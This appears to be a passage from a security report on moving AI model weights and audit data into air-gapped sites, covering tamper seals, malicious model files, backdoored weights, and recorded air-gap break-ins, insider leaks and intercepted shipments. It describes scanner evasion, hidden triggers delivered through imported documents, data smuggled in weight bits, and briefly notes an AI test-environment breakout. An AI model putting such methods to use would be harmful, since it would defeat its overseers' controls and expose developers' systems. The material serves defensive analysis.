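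An attacker can also cast doubt on a box of audit records just by cutting its seal, even if the records are untouched. Signed copies held elsewhere would limit the harm, since the recipient could compare the two sets.

### Seals that erase a secret

An ordinary seal must keep evidence of tampering until somebody inspects it, so an intruder has time to hide the evidence or fit a new seal. Johnston's team proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret when the sender closes the container and erases that secret as soon as a sensor detects an opening. An intruder then has nothing to repair, and a copy of the seal is useless without the secret.

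One prototype, the Time Trap, used about $8 of parts. It sits inside the container and computes a new two-letter code every minute from a secret key. When the container opens, it displays the time and that minute's code, then erases the key. The recipient reads both to the sender over a phone line, which doesn't need to be secure, and the sender uses the same key to check them. Each letter has 13 possible values, so an intruder who fakes the display has a 1 in 169 chance of guessing the code for the minute when the recipient opens the container. Reading out the code also proves that the recipient inspected the seal.

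The team built these seals and naturally favors them, but it lists problems including battery life, false alarms, control of the secret keys, and attackers who get past the sensors. A flat battery also looks exactly like tampering. These problems matter little on a trip of a few hours but become important for a server that has to stay sealed for a year. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) suggests a version for moving cargo that regularly transmits an "all OK" code that only the owner can predict. Unlike an alarm, this signal can't be blocked without alerting the owner. However, a courier's case may be easier to follow if it transmits.

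Demand has been weak. Johnston and Warner put "Nobody is interested in better seals" first in their list of obstacles. Some work on seals for nuclear inspectors has continued. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes a Sandia prototype made of a material that "bruises" visibly when someone tampers with it, which makes damage hard for inspectors to overlook.

### Who plugs in an unfamiliar drive

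One danger is that people connect drives nobody sent them. In April 2015, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested this by leaving 297 drives around the University of Illinois campus at Urbana-Champaign (*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*). People took 290 of them (98%) and opened at least one file on 135 (45%). The first drive was connected less than six minutes after it was dropped, and the median time to connection was 6.9 hours.

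The files were web pages that loaded an image from the researchers' server, so the team could tell when someone opened one. They couldn't detect people who connected a drive without opening a file, so the share who plugged one in is between 45% and 98%. They also couldn't detect files opened on a computer without internet access, which is the case that matters most here.

The drives came in five versions. Finders opened 53% of those with keys attached, 50% of those labelled "confidential" or as exam solutions, and 45% of those with no label. They opened only 29% of those with a return address, although with about 60 drives of each kind the difference could be due to chance. In a follow-up survey, 68% of respondents said they wanted to find the owner and 18% said they were curious. Many had both motives, since nearly half of those who opened a drive with personal files looked at the holiday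 photos first. Two thirds of respondents took no precautions, and some of the rest used the university's computers to avoid risking their own.

Other tests have given figures both higher and lower than the Illinois one, but none has found that people have stopped opening drives they find. Tischer and colleagues cite three informal reports in which people opened 59%, 68% and 75% of the drives, and a master's thesis in which people opened 11 of 30 drives in a commercial area and 11 of 30 in a residential one. The trade association CompTIA had 200 drives dropped in four US cities later in 2015, according to Bitdefender, a security company. Security Magazine's *Study Highlights Poor Security Habits* (2015) reports that nearly one finder in five used the drive in a risky way. That measure was stricter because finders had to send an email or click a link. In a more recent test, people activated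 only 8.5% of 235 dropped drives. Paperjam's *The red USB key, the little weakness that will lose you* (2025), on a test reported in Luxembourg, concludes that the habit persists.

### From a campus to cleared staff

Students are an imperfect stand-in for people with security clearances, who get training and can lose their jobs for connecting an unknown device. But the finders in Illinois knew about as much about computer security as others at the university, and they took fewer risks than the general population, except in sport and leisure. Staff may have been no more careful than students. Finders opened 53% of the drives left in car parks, the highest share of any type of location, and five of the six car parks were for faculty and staff only.

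If cleared staff opened found drives at a hundredth of the Illinois rate, or 0.45%, an attacker who scattered 100 drives near the site would still have a 36% chance that someone opened at least one, assuming the finders acted independently. Most finders would presumably use an ordinary office or home computer. For the attacker to reach an isolated machine, a finder would also have to break the rule about what may be connected to it, which should be much rarer. Nobody has published a comparable test on such a site.

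The return-address result suggests a cheap precaution, a well-known desk where people can hand in found drives. If people plug in drives mainly to be helpful, the desk gives them another way to help. Software that accepts only approved devices also helps, but it is not enough alone. Tischer and colleagues cite work from 2014 showing that an attacker can reprogram a drive to act as a keyboard and type commands, and a reprogrammed device could also imitate an approved one.

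For a planned transfer, the rate at which people connect drives they find matters less than the risk of substitution. The recipient expects a drive and will connect whatever arrives in the right container, so an attacker who swaps it doesn't need anyone to be curious or careless. The seal and the serial number can reveal a swap, which makes them useful even when the data is encrypted.

### What each check can catch

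Checking the signature shows whether the file changed after the developer signed it. The remaining risks need other checks.

| What went wrong | Signature check | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the file in transit | Fails, so the site rejects the file | Not needed |
| Someone changed the drive's electronics | Passes | Seal inspection; a separate inspection machine limits the damage |
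| The file contained malicious code when the developer signed it | Passes | A scanner, restricted loading, or a format that can't hold code |
| The weights were already altered to misbehave | Passes | Tests of the model's behaviour, sometimes |

The last two rows show failures at the source. They are as likely to reach the destination over a network as on a drive, but they can do more harm at an isolated site, because its owners may have relaxed other defences, assuming that nothing hostile can get in.

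### Code inside a model file

A weights file needs to hold only numbers, but many models come in formats that can also run code. The best known is pickle, the standard Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can call other functions. An attacker can add an instruction that starts a program when someone loads the model. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns against opening untrusted pickle files, and that PyTorch, a leading AI framework, offers a restricted mode for loading only weights.

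A safer choice is a format that holds only numbers and a description of their layout, such as safetensors. *PickleBall* (2025) cites a 2023 assessment of the safetensors software by the security firm Trail of Bits. It also cites a report on hijacking the conversion of models to safetensors on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A safe format keeps code out of the file, but an attacker who controls the conversion could still change the numbers.

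The program that reads the file can also have flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) identified vulnerabilities in Keras, a Python library for building and training neural networks, and Skops, a Python library for saving and loading models. The test files for these flaws opened a command shell on the machine that loaded them, which would let an attacker run other commands. A connected computer can install a fix within days of its release, but an isolated site that accepts software updates four times a year may wait three months while the flaw is public knowledge.

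Weights can also hide data without any code. Changing the last bit of each number barely affects most models, and in a model with a trillion parameters those bits add up to 125 GB. An attacker could use them to smuggle malware in, but it couldn't run until another program extracted it. An insider could also smuggle data out, for example by hiding stolen evaluation transcripts in a weights file approved to leave. Rounding the weights to fewer bits would destroy most such hidden data, but the rounded version would need a new signature.

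### Scanning on entry

Scanners check model files for malicious code before anyone loads them. *Beyond F1* describes several that work in different ways. ModelScan looks for unsafe function calls, Fickling translates pickle instructions into readable form, and ModelAudit inspects the file's structure. PickleBall instead restricts what a file can do while it loads, which helps when a scanner has missed something.

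Scanners miss model files built to evade them. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a new scanner, used seven test files that got past existing scanners by exploiting complicated ways of loading a model. All seven loaded and ran their code, which only printed a harmless message. Seven files built to evade scanners don't give a general detection rate, and researchers with a new scanner have a reason to pick cases the old ones miss. But an intelligence agency would choose its file the same way, by testing it against every scanner it could download.

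*Beyond F1* also measures how often scanners return a verdict, which an ordinary accuracy score can hide. Suppose a scanner fails to finish on 20% of malicious files and catches 95% of the rest. A site that accepts files whose scans didn't finish will let in 24% of malicious files. If it rejects those files, it will let in only 4%.

An organisation that installs four models a year can have a person look at every doubtful file, which a public site with a huge number of uploads can't do. It can also refuse all pickle files, which is probably the strongest measure in this section for the effort it takes. The refusal has to cover the scripts and settings that come with the weights, since a safe weights file gives little protection if the accompanying script runs an attacker's code.

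The inspection machine should verify the signature first, because computing a hash only reads the bytes and doesn't run anything in the file. It can then scan the contents and, if necessary, convert them to a format without code. A second person signs the converted version. The file should then move to the protected system through a data diode or on a fresh drive from the site's own stock, so that the courier's drive is never connected to the protected system. Afterwards staff wipe the inspection machine, since a malicious file may have exploited a flaw in the scanner itself.

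Audit information is easier to make safe. The recipient can ask for scores and logs as plain text, and can even retype a one-page incident report from paper.

### Weights altered to misbehave

An attacker who can change the weights before the developer signs them can plant a backdoor without adding code to the file. The backdoor could, for example, make the model write insecure software whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. The scanners described above look for code and suspicious file structures, so they don't check what the model has learned.

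Rerunning the developer's published tests and comparing the scores can help reveal a change that affects the model's general behaviour. A hidden trigger is much harder to find this way. If the trigger is any four words in order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 200,000 years. Searching the weights for unusual patterns works better than guessing, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model has no trigger.

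For now, protecting the weights at the source is more dependable. The developer can keep signed records of each training stage, require two people to approve any change to the weights, and have an outside evaluator hash the exact files it tested. These measures don't help if an attacker tampered with the training data before the developer made the first record.

Isolation makes a hidden trigger harder to use, because an outsider can't type the trigger phrase into the model directly. The attacker has to get it into something the site imports, such as a document that staff later ask the model to summarise. Site operators who worry about altered weights should therefore screen imported documents as well as models, and limit what the model can do without a person's approval.

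## Recorded break-ins to isolated networks

Attackers have entered isolated networks many times, and in the documented cases they usually relied on somebody carrying their software in on a USB drive. The broadest public review, by the Slovak security company ESET (2021), compared 17 frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) for attacking air-gapped networks. Some appeared 15 years apart, and four came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to move data across the gap. They were used for espionage, and at least one was also used for sabotage.

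### How a drive connects two networks

Most of the frameworks let the attackers work from a distance, in roughly four steps.

1. The attackers infect a computer that has internet access, for example through an email attachment.
2. Their program waits until someone plugs in a USB drive, then adds malicious code to it.
3. Someone carries the drive to an isolated computer, where the code runs, collects files and saves them on the drive.
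4. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the program there sends the files to the attackers. Some frameworks also put new commands on the drive for the next trip.

About half of the frameworks could only carry data outward, so the attackers couldn't change the instructions of the program on the isolated side. It had a fixed task, such as copying certain kinds of document. Most of the two-way frameworks accepted only a few simple commands. In rarer cases, no connected computer was involved, and the evidence suggested that someone at the site prepared the drive, plugged it in and took the data away.

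More than three quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or autorun, a Windows feature that starts a program as soon as someone connects a drive. The best-known shortcut flaw let code run without further action by the user. Microsoft patched more than ten critical shortcut flaws in the decade before the review, though isolated computers often get such patches late.

ESET found no confirmed attack that used radio, sound, light or heat to cross an air gap. It mentions alleged sightings, but nobody has published a peer-reviewed analysis of one. ESET therefore sensibly advises defenders to deal with removable drives first. The finding supports that advice better than it supports the claim that covert channels don't work, because attackers have little need for such channels while people carry drives in and out.

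### agent.btz in the US military's networks

In October 2008, NSA analysts noticed that a program inside the US military's classified networks was trying to contact a computer outside them. The program was a worm called agent.btz, which copied itself onto any drive plugged into an infected computer and could then infect the next computer that used the drive. According to Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, it had circulated on the internet for months and had reached a NATO government's military computers that June. It infected both the US military's network for secret material and the one for top-secret intelligence.

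Accounts of how the code got in differ. Lynn (2010), then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that a foreign intelligence agency had put it on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Garamone (2010), in *Lynn*, reported that Lynn also said someone had used a drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Nakashima's sources thought somebody in Afghanistan had probably used a drive at an internet cafe and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the first infected one.

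In a more popular version, somebody picked up a drive in a car park, as people did in the Illinois experiment. Kaspersky's *Agent.btz* says the company doesn't know whether that story is accurate. If Lynn's explanation is right, the break-in happened during an ordinary transfer and didn't require anyone to be curious about a strange drive.

It is also uncertain whether anyone aimed the worm at the military. In *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, Shachtman (2010) reports that people who had worked on the clean-up doubted it. The worm was a variant of one that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk. Lynn replied that it was tied to a foreign intelligence service, and that a compromise by such a modest threat showed how badly the military needed a new approach. In 2011, Kaspersky detected the worm on about 63,000 users' computers in 147 countries, far beyond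 any military target. A site can evidently be infected by malware in general circulation, even if it isn't important enough for anyone to attack.

To get data out, the worm could contact its server directly if it had an internet connection; otherwise, it saved information about the infected computer in a file on the drive. Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that the worm reached its server or delivered secret documents to an enemy. An officer told Shachtman that it was unclear whether any information got out. Shachtman adds that the two classified networks had only very thin connections to the public internet, which would have limited any theft. The networks were therefore not strictly air-gapped.

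The clean-up took nearly 14 months. After more than a month, the head of US Strategic Command still couldn't find out how many computers were on the network. The Pentagon closed the worm's route by banning thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010, which annoyed officers in the field who needed them to download combat imagery and share reports.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was malware meant to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed the attack from its code and from what was known of the plant. He writes that an attacker had to install the early version directly on a computer or pass along a USB stick with an infected configuration file for the plant's Siemens controllers. Opening the file in the engineering software infected the computer. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* likewise reports that the program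 spread by infecting project files on any removable drive someone connected.

A configuration file that runs an attacker's code when an engineer opens it resembles the malicious model files described earlier. The recipients expected the file and had a good reason to open it. A later version of the malware could spread without the engineering software, over local networks and on USB sticks. The attackers had also signed it with stolen digital certificates, so it passed Windows' signature check as legitimate driver software.

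Langner thinks the attackers got in by infecting contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's and who carried their laptops and USB sticks inside. Other evidence supports him. Symantec's researchers studied 3,280 samples of Stuxnet, representing about 12,000 infections, and traced them all to ten machines, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*. Prince (2011), in *Symantec*, adds that the infections led back to five organisations in Iran. A site that receives model weights also has contractors, such as the technicians who maintain its servers and cooling, and their laptops need the same checks as a courier's drive.

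Stuxnet needed no return path to do damage. The early version closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges while showing the operators 21 seconds of recorded normal readings on a loop. Infected computers with internet access reported to the attackers' servers, but when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked that traffic in August 2010, Stuxnet continued on its own. An inward data diode wouldn't have prevented the sabotage if the infected file had come through it. The same is true of altered weights or code that spoils a training run, since neither has to send anything back.

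Someone submitted a sample of the early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian firm, found the later version in 2010. By then, Stuxnet was on roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. Langner attributes the spread to contractors who connected infected laptops to other clients' networks. The features that helped the later version spread also made it much easier to recognise as malware.

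### Fanny's hidden storage

Fanny is a worm from an exceptionally well-equipped espionage group that Kaspersky calls the Equation Group. It used two software flaws that were unknown to the manufacturer at the time and later appeared in Stuxnet. According to Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation*, a victim typically plugged in a USB drive and opened it in the Windows file browser, and the infection took seconds.

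Fanny reserved about 1 megabyte of space on each new drive, which Windows, macOS and Linux would not display. On an isolated computer, it used this space to save the computer's name, the user's name and a list of running programs. When someone later connected the drive to an infected computer with internet access, the attackers could collect this information and leave commands for the drive's next connection to an isolated computer. Kaspersky's *Equation group* describes mapping air-gapped networks as the worm's main purpose.

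One megabyte holds ten 100-kilobyte incident reports or more than 30,000 encryption keys. Taking out 2 TB of weights one megabyte at a time would need two million trips. But Fanny could also copy chosen files to the rest of the drive and mark them as hidden, so the limit was the drive's free space. A drive large enough to deliver the weights is also large enough to take them out again, so reusing one to save a few hundred dollars would not be worth the risk.

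Fanny is date-stamped July 2008, and Kaspersky had a copy that December. Kaspersky's software classified the worm as a common type of criminal malware. The company thinks part of the program deliberately imitated such malware so that people would delete it without looking closely. Kaspersky didn't recognise what it had until research in 2014. It then took control of the worm's server address and counted over 11,200 internet addresses contacting it in five months, 59% of them in Pakistan. These were connections over the internet, so the count doesn't show how many isolated networks Fanny reached, and nobody outside the group knows the worm's true target.

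### GoldenJackal

ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes the most recent of the four cases. GoldenJackal, an espionage group, attacked a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in the late summer of 2019 and again in July 2021, and repeatedly attacked a government organisation in the European Union from May 2022 to March 2024. At the embassy, the group used custom tools that ESET has not seen elsewhere. One of them, GoldenDealer, delivered programs to isolated computers. Once it was running, the attack could continue without further action by the user.

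In the later attacks, the group used a second, modular toolset to assign different jobs to different infected computers. ESET says that some collected and processed interesting files, some distributed files and commands to other machines, and some sent the stolen files out. This division suits a partly isolated organisation, where the computer holding the secrets may not be the one with internet access. ESET considers it unusual for one group to deploy two separate toolsets against air-gapped systems within five years.

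TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* says that GoldenJackal used USB drives and stole sensitive information. Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* says only that theft was very likely the group's goal. It adds that ESET identified the 2019 attack by analysing the group's toolset. An organisation that finds malware on an isolated network should share it with researchers if it can, because the malware may reveal an older break-in elsewhere.

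### The permitted route was the way in

In all four cases, drives carried the malware, and none of the attackers needed to defeat the air gap. An isolated network still needs files from outside, so its staff have a permitted way to bring them in. The attackers put the malware on the drives or laptops that people already used for this.

If malware infects the drive at the source, the drive will be dangerous even if the courier is honest, the seal is intact and the serial number is correct. The computer that writes the drive therefore needs as much attention as the journey, and ideally staff use it for nothing else. Checking the signature on the weights at the destination isn't enough either, because Fanny's code ran when someone opened the drive, before they would have checked anything on it. Opening the drive on a separate inspection machine first at least keeps that code away from the protected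 system.

What an attacker can do next depends on where drives are allowed to go.

| Use of drives | Can malicious code enter? | Can data leave by drive? | Can attackers adjust the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same drives travel in and out | Yes | Yes | Yes, after each round trip |
| Drives go in and staff destroy them there | Yes | No | Only blindly, with a later delivery |
| New drives carry data out only | Only if the new drive is already infected | Yes | No |

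Deliveries of weights fit the second row, since the recipient doesn't have to send the drive back. Exports of audit information fit the third. A site that does both gives an attacker a complete path again, because malicious code can arrive on one drive and copy stolen data to another. A small outgoing drive limits how much data a thief can remove at once. Removing 2 TB of weights on a 1 GB drive would take 2,000 trips, or 200 if the thief compressed them tenfold. At one audit report a week, 200 trips take almost four years. Keys and incident reports can still fit on a small drive, so somebody should also check its contents before it leaves.

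In 2026, AI developers found that test environments they believed were isolated had working connections to the outside, as in the breakout at OpenAI that Croxton described. Isolation has to be physical, and someone has to check it by looking for connections and trying to reach the outside from within.

### What isolation still made difficult

Getting a worm onto an isolated network can be easy, as agent.btz showed, but making it do something useful there is much harder. According to Langner, Stuxnet's creators needed detailed knowledge of the plant. He concludes that they must also have tested the attack on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones would have behaved differently. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) lists further components, including tools to evade antivirus software and a way for infected computers to update one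 another. ESET classes the attackers behind all 17 frameworks as advanced, persistent groups, and SecurityWeek notes that researchers have attributed some of the frameworks to states with high confidence.

Attackers may find it easier to prepare for an AI system than for Natanz. Langner warns that attacks on facilities with standard equipment need fewer resources than Stuxnet did. Many AI developers use similar chips and software, so an attacker could buy or rent a comparable server and practise on it. However, the 17 frameworks ESET reviewed attacked only Windows, while AI servers commonly run Linux. Some ready-made tools therefore wouldn't work on those servers, but an attacker could still use them against a Windows computer that prepares or inspects drives.

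Isolation also slows attackers down. Suppose they need to receive a list of what their program found before they can send instructions on which files to take. On an ordinary network, this exchange could take minutes. On an isolated network where staff carry the same drive in and out every day, the attackers can have the files on the second day. If the drive makes one round trip every three months, they have to wait three months for the second trip, and any mistake delays them another three. If staff destroy each drive, the list never leaves by that route.

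The delay matters less for sabotage, and less to a patient intelligence service that wants documents than to a rival that wants this year's model. GoldenJackal's campaign against the European organisation lasted almost two years.

### Known break-ins don't give a failure rate

The four cases show how attackers get into isolated networks but give little evidence of how often they do. Nobody publishes how many such networks exist or how many have kept attackers out, so the cases can't confirm or refute RAND's estimate that an ordinary operation by a capable intelligence agency has a 20–40% chance of getting into an air-gapped network.

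The number of break-ins is uncertain too. Security companies find much of the malware they study through reports their products send from customers' computers, but isolated computers don't send these reports. ESET calls this a significant blind spot and notes that several frameworks were active for many years before anyone exposed them. Researchers are more likely to find malware that also spreads on connected computers, as agent.btz and Stuxnet did. They might never see a program that ran only on one isolated network and left it on a single drive.

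ESET's definition introduces another bias by counting only malware that can communicate offline across the gap. This leaves out malware that enters, damages something and never communicates again, as well as employees who copy files by hand. A developer could therefore block every technique in the review and still lose its weights to someone with permission to handle the drive.

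## Recorded failures of couriers, custodians and shipments

People authorised to handle secret material have sold it, lost it and kept false records of it. Outsiders have opened parcels in transit and sent them on. Inquiries, court cases and leaked documents describe examples of each, mostly from governments. In several, the organisation already had a written rule that should have prevented the failure.

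### John Walker sells the Navy's keys

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, photocopied a list of cipher settings and put it in his pocket. The next day he drove to Washington and walked into the Soviet embassy. The list gave the following month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, paid him a few thousand dollars as a first instalment. Walker and the three people he recruited went on supplying keys and documents until 1985.

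The Navy's radio ciphers were probably sound, so the Soviets needed a cipher machine and the matching key list to read its messages. In January 1968 Walker delivered a key list for the KW-7, which the U.S. Naval Institute calls the cipher machine US forces used most. Later that month North Korea captured the spy ship USS *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board. The Navy knew the machine had been captured, but a good cipher stays secure after such a loss if the keys remain secret. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) cites a KGB defector who said Walker's material let the Soviets decipher over a million messages.

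Walker's superiors had good reasons to trust him. His efficiency reports were excellent, and he had passed a psychological evaluation for people with access to nuclear weapons. He used his status as an armed forces courier to take documents from headquarters to his room, where he photographed them. When he needed proof that his security clearance had been renewed, he forged it.

Smith, a navy captain, argues that the Navy's procedures for handling keys would have been adequate to stop him if everyone had followed them. Laura Heath, an army major, disagrees in a master's thesis whose abstract appears in Schneier (2009), *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*. She found that far too many people had access to the keys, and that the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying even in theory. Her point about audits is hard to dispute, because a key list that someone has photocopied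 is still in the safe when auditors count the lists.

The FBI learned of Walker from his ex-wife in November 1984, not from an audit. The agent who interviewed her thought she had been drinking and recommended no action. A supervisor noticed the report a month later during a routine check of inactive files, and the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985. According to Smith, a naval intelligence analyst had seen signs since the early 1970s that the Soviets knew things they should not have known. When investigators looked into such signs, they usually blamed careless talk or predictable ship movements.

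A two-person rule would have made it much harder to copy a key list. Suppose six people can each open a safe alone, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 5.9%. If opening the safe takes one person from each of two groups of three, the attacker needs a corrupt person in each group, and the chance falls to 0.09%. But this calculation assumes that the six people's loyalties are independent, and Walker recruited a navy friend, his brother and his son.

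The key to an encrypted drive of model weights is as easy to copy as a key list, and copying either leaves the original in place. If hardware used the key without displaying it, as the SL5 draft requires of accelerators, a custodian would have nothing to photocopy. The unencrypted weights would also need guarding, since a modern 2 TB drive fits inside a soda can, as Walker's first deliveries to the KGB had to.

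### Chelsea Manning copies files to disc

In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from classified systems. She carried files out of the secure workplace on rewritable CDs and later sent the material to WikiLeaks. The Pentagon had banned thumb drives after the agent.btz infection, and the ban was still in force when she started, but her workstation could write CDs.

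Encryption on the network couldn't stop her, because her job gave her permission to read the files. Requiring a second person to approve every disc, or giving her a workstation without a disc writer, probably would have stopped her. A log of disc writing would have revealed the copying only if somebody had read it.

Manning, like Walker, was reported by someone she had told. In May 2010 she described her leak in online chats with Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who contacted the authorities. Server logs then helped prosecutors show what she had searched for and downloaded.

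Model weights would have been hard to move this way because of their size. A CD holds about 700 MB, so 2 TB of weights would fill nearly 2,900 CDs. A gigabyte of evaluation transcripts would fit on two.

### Two discs lost in the British tax authority's post

In October 2007, staff at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, posted two discs to the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, but the discs never arrived. They held details of 25 million child benefit recipients, according to Out-Law News (2008).

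*Review of information security at HM Revenue and Customs* (Poynter, 2008) found that the auditors had asked for a large sample of the data earlier that year and had tried to have the sensitive details removed, mainly to make the file smaller. HMRC staff worried about the cost of preparing a sample, so they supplied a complete copy that they already had in March, and did the same in October. Software on a stand-alone HMRC computer, kept in an alarmed room with an entry code, could have produced the sample at virtually no cost, but nobody involved in the request explored that option.

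HMRC's guidance limited the auditors to material they reasonably required and called for a clear explanation of why they needed it, but one official wrote to colleagues that the auditors had an "absolute right" to see any records. An AI developer could make the same mistake with an outside evaluator. Sending only the records the evaluator needs reduces the harm from a loss through any channel. The evaluator should choose the sample, though, so that the developer can't leave out bad results.

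The discs travelled in HMRC's internal post, which the courier company TNT ran. The sender believed this service was secure and traceable, but nobody had recorded the parcel and TNT could not trace it. HMRC policy required an auditable delivery method, and TNT offered one, but very few of the staff involved knew of the policy. Poynter's team found no malice. More than 30 HMRC officials from four departments, none of them senior, had played some part. The Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC, 2008) called the data handling "woefully inadequate" but did not blame individual staff for the loss.

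The loss came to light because the auditors were waiting for the discs. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament on 20 November that HMRC had then sent a second set by registered post, which did arrive. By mid-January 2008 the police were winding down their search for the first set.

The discs had only a limited password. Strong encryption, with the key sent separately, would have made the loss almost harmless. Tracking would have shown where the parcel disappeared and might have helped recover it. Accountancy Age's *Child benefit data loss a communication muddle, claims Poynter* reports the finding that delivery by hand could have prevented the loss. Poynter recommended that HMRC move to electronic communication in the longer term, according to Taxation (2008). A named courier is better than untracked post, but for routine audits of ordinary size an encrypted link avoids the trip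 and keeps a record of each transfer.

### Los Alamos drives that disappeared and discs that never existed

On 7 May 2000, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives were missing from a vault. Each was about the size of a deck of cards and held sensitive nuclear weapons data for an emergency team that disables nuclear devices. Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed the incident for the president and the energy secretary in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*. They write that the laboratory's director learned of the loss only on 1 June, although the rules required staff to report it to senior managers within eight hours.

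On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside the secure area. Searchers had already checked that room repeatedly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. One official guessed that whoever had the drives was afraid to come forward. Baker and Hamilton reached no conclusion about who had moved the drives or whether anyone had copied them.

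At a U.S. House hearing, the subcommittee's chairman said that 26 people could take the drives from the vault at any time without creating a written record. Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000) puts the last full inventory in January, so the drives may have been missing for five months. A sign-out sheet might have shown who had them, if that person signed it, but not whether the person copied them. Encryption would have protected the data from an outsider, but some of the 26 presumably needed the key for their work.

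Some staff argued that the drives did not count as missing until 30 May, when colleagues established that the drives had not gone to another laboratory for an exercise. Managers rejected this argument, but when hand-carried drives travel often, an absence can seem innocent. The record should therefore give a return time, and someone must raise the alarm if the drive is not back by then.

Baker and Hamilton also thought that punishment had become part of the problem. They recommended ending the Energy Department's "zero tolerance" policy on information security so that staff could report mistakes without fearing undue reprisals. The Los Angeles Times article *Los Alamos Security Reports in Question* (2000) says the department's inspector general found legitimate concerns that the laboratory was not accurately reporting its overall security, and mentions pressure from managers.

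After the 2000 incident, Los Alamos introduced bar codes and sign-out sheets for its hard drives, but another drive later went missing, according to *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos* by the watchdog group POGO. The laboratory at one point said it had destroyed that drive, but POGO says there is no evidence of this. Ten disks were unaccounted for in a December 2003 inventory, the Sun Journal reports, and another went missing in May 2004.

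On 7 July 2004 an inventory failed to find two more classified discs. Physics Today's *Los Alamos halts work in wake of apparent security breach* (2004) reports that the director stopped most work at the laboratory on 15 July. From 26 July the stand-down covered work with classified removable media throughout the Energy Department, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004).

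Someone had recorded bar codes for the two discs, but the discs had never been made, according to NNBW's *'Missing' disks at Los Alamos never existed*, and the FBI confirmed this. The department still cut the fee it paid the University of California for running the laboratory, because the investigation had revealed severe weaknesses. The Los Angeles Times (2005) puts the cut at $5.1 million and SpaceWar at $5.8 million. The higher figure fits better with the newspaper's own statement that the university kept about a third of its $8.7 million fee.

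Los Alamos had tens of thousands of removable items. If it had 50,000, and errors in one record in 10,000 made an item appear to be missing, an inventory would show five false losses. A developer with 20 drives and the same error rate would expect 0.002 false losses, so it should take any missing drive seriously. It can also prevent such errors by having software record the drive's serial number and the file's hash as it writes to the drive. A second person can then check that the drive exists before signing the entry.

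### Parcels that somebody opened on the way

In 2009 scientists from several countries attended a conference in Houston, and the organisers later posted them a CD-ROM of photographs. Some participants received an altered disc. Kaspersky found that the disc automatically ran a program that tried three Windows flaws in turn to gain administrator rights. Two of the flaws were unknown to Microsoft at the time. The program showed the photographs and installed spyware belonging to the Equation Group, the organisation behind the Fanny worm.

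The altered disc was designed to stop infecting computers after 1 July 2010, which made later discovery less likely. Kaspersky described the operation publicly in 2015. The company presumes that the group used this method only for important victims it could not otherwise reach, but doesn't know how the attackers obtained the discs. Zeus News reproduces an article about an earlier case, in 2002 or 2003, in which the group altered an installation disc for Oracle's database software. That case is more like a delivery of model weights, because the recipient expected software and intended to install it.

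The NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal document that later leaked, explains how the agency intercepts shipments.

1. The agency intercepts a shipment of servers, routers or similar equipment on its way to a target.
2. Staff redirect it to a secret location, open the packages carefully and install a beacon, a hidden device or program that later contacts the agency.
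3. They repackage the equipment and return it to transit.
4. In one case the beacon made contact after several months, and the agency used it to explore the target's network.

The document ranks such operations among the unit's most productive because they give access to hard-to-enter networks. An NSA brief (2013) describes a similar operation against a segregated network. Analysts discovered detailed plans for a classified internet telephone system and tracked an equipment order for it. A joint team then intercepted the shipment overseas. An isolated site is therefore exposed through its equipment purchases even if it never accepts a drive from outside.

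These are the agency's own accounts, written for its staff, and they include neither a total nor a success rate. Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, reviewed allegations based on the 2010 document and noted in its *Customer Recommendations* that the document contained no information about specific Cisco products or about the techniques. However, photographs of agency staff opening a Cisco box had become public in 2014, according to *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015). Cisco responded by shipping some equipment to false addresses, so that an interceptor would not know which parcel to open.

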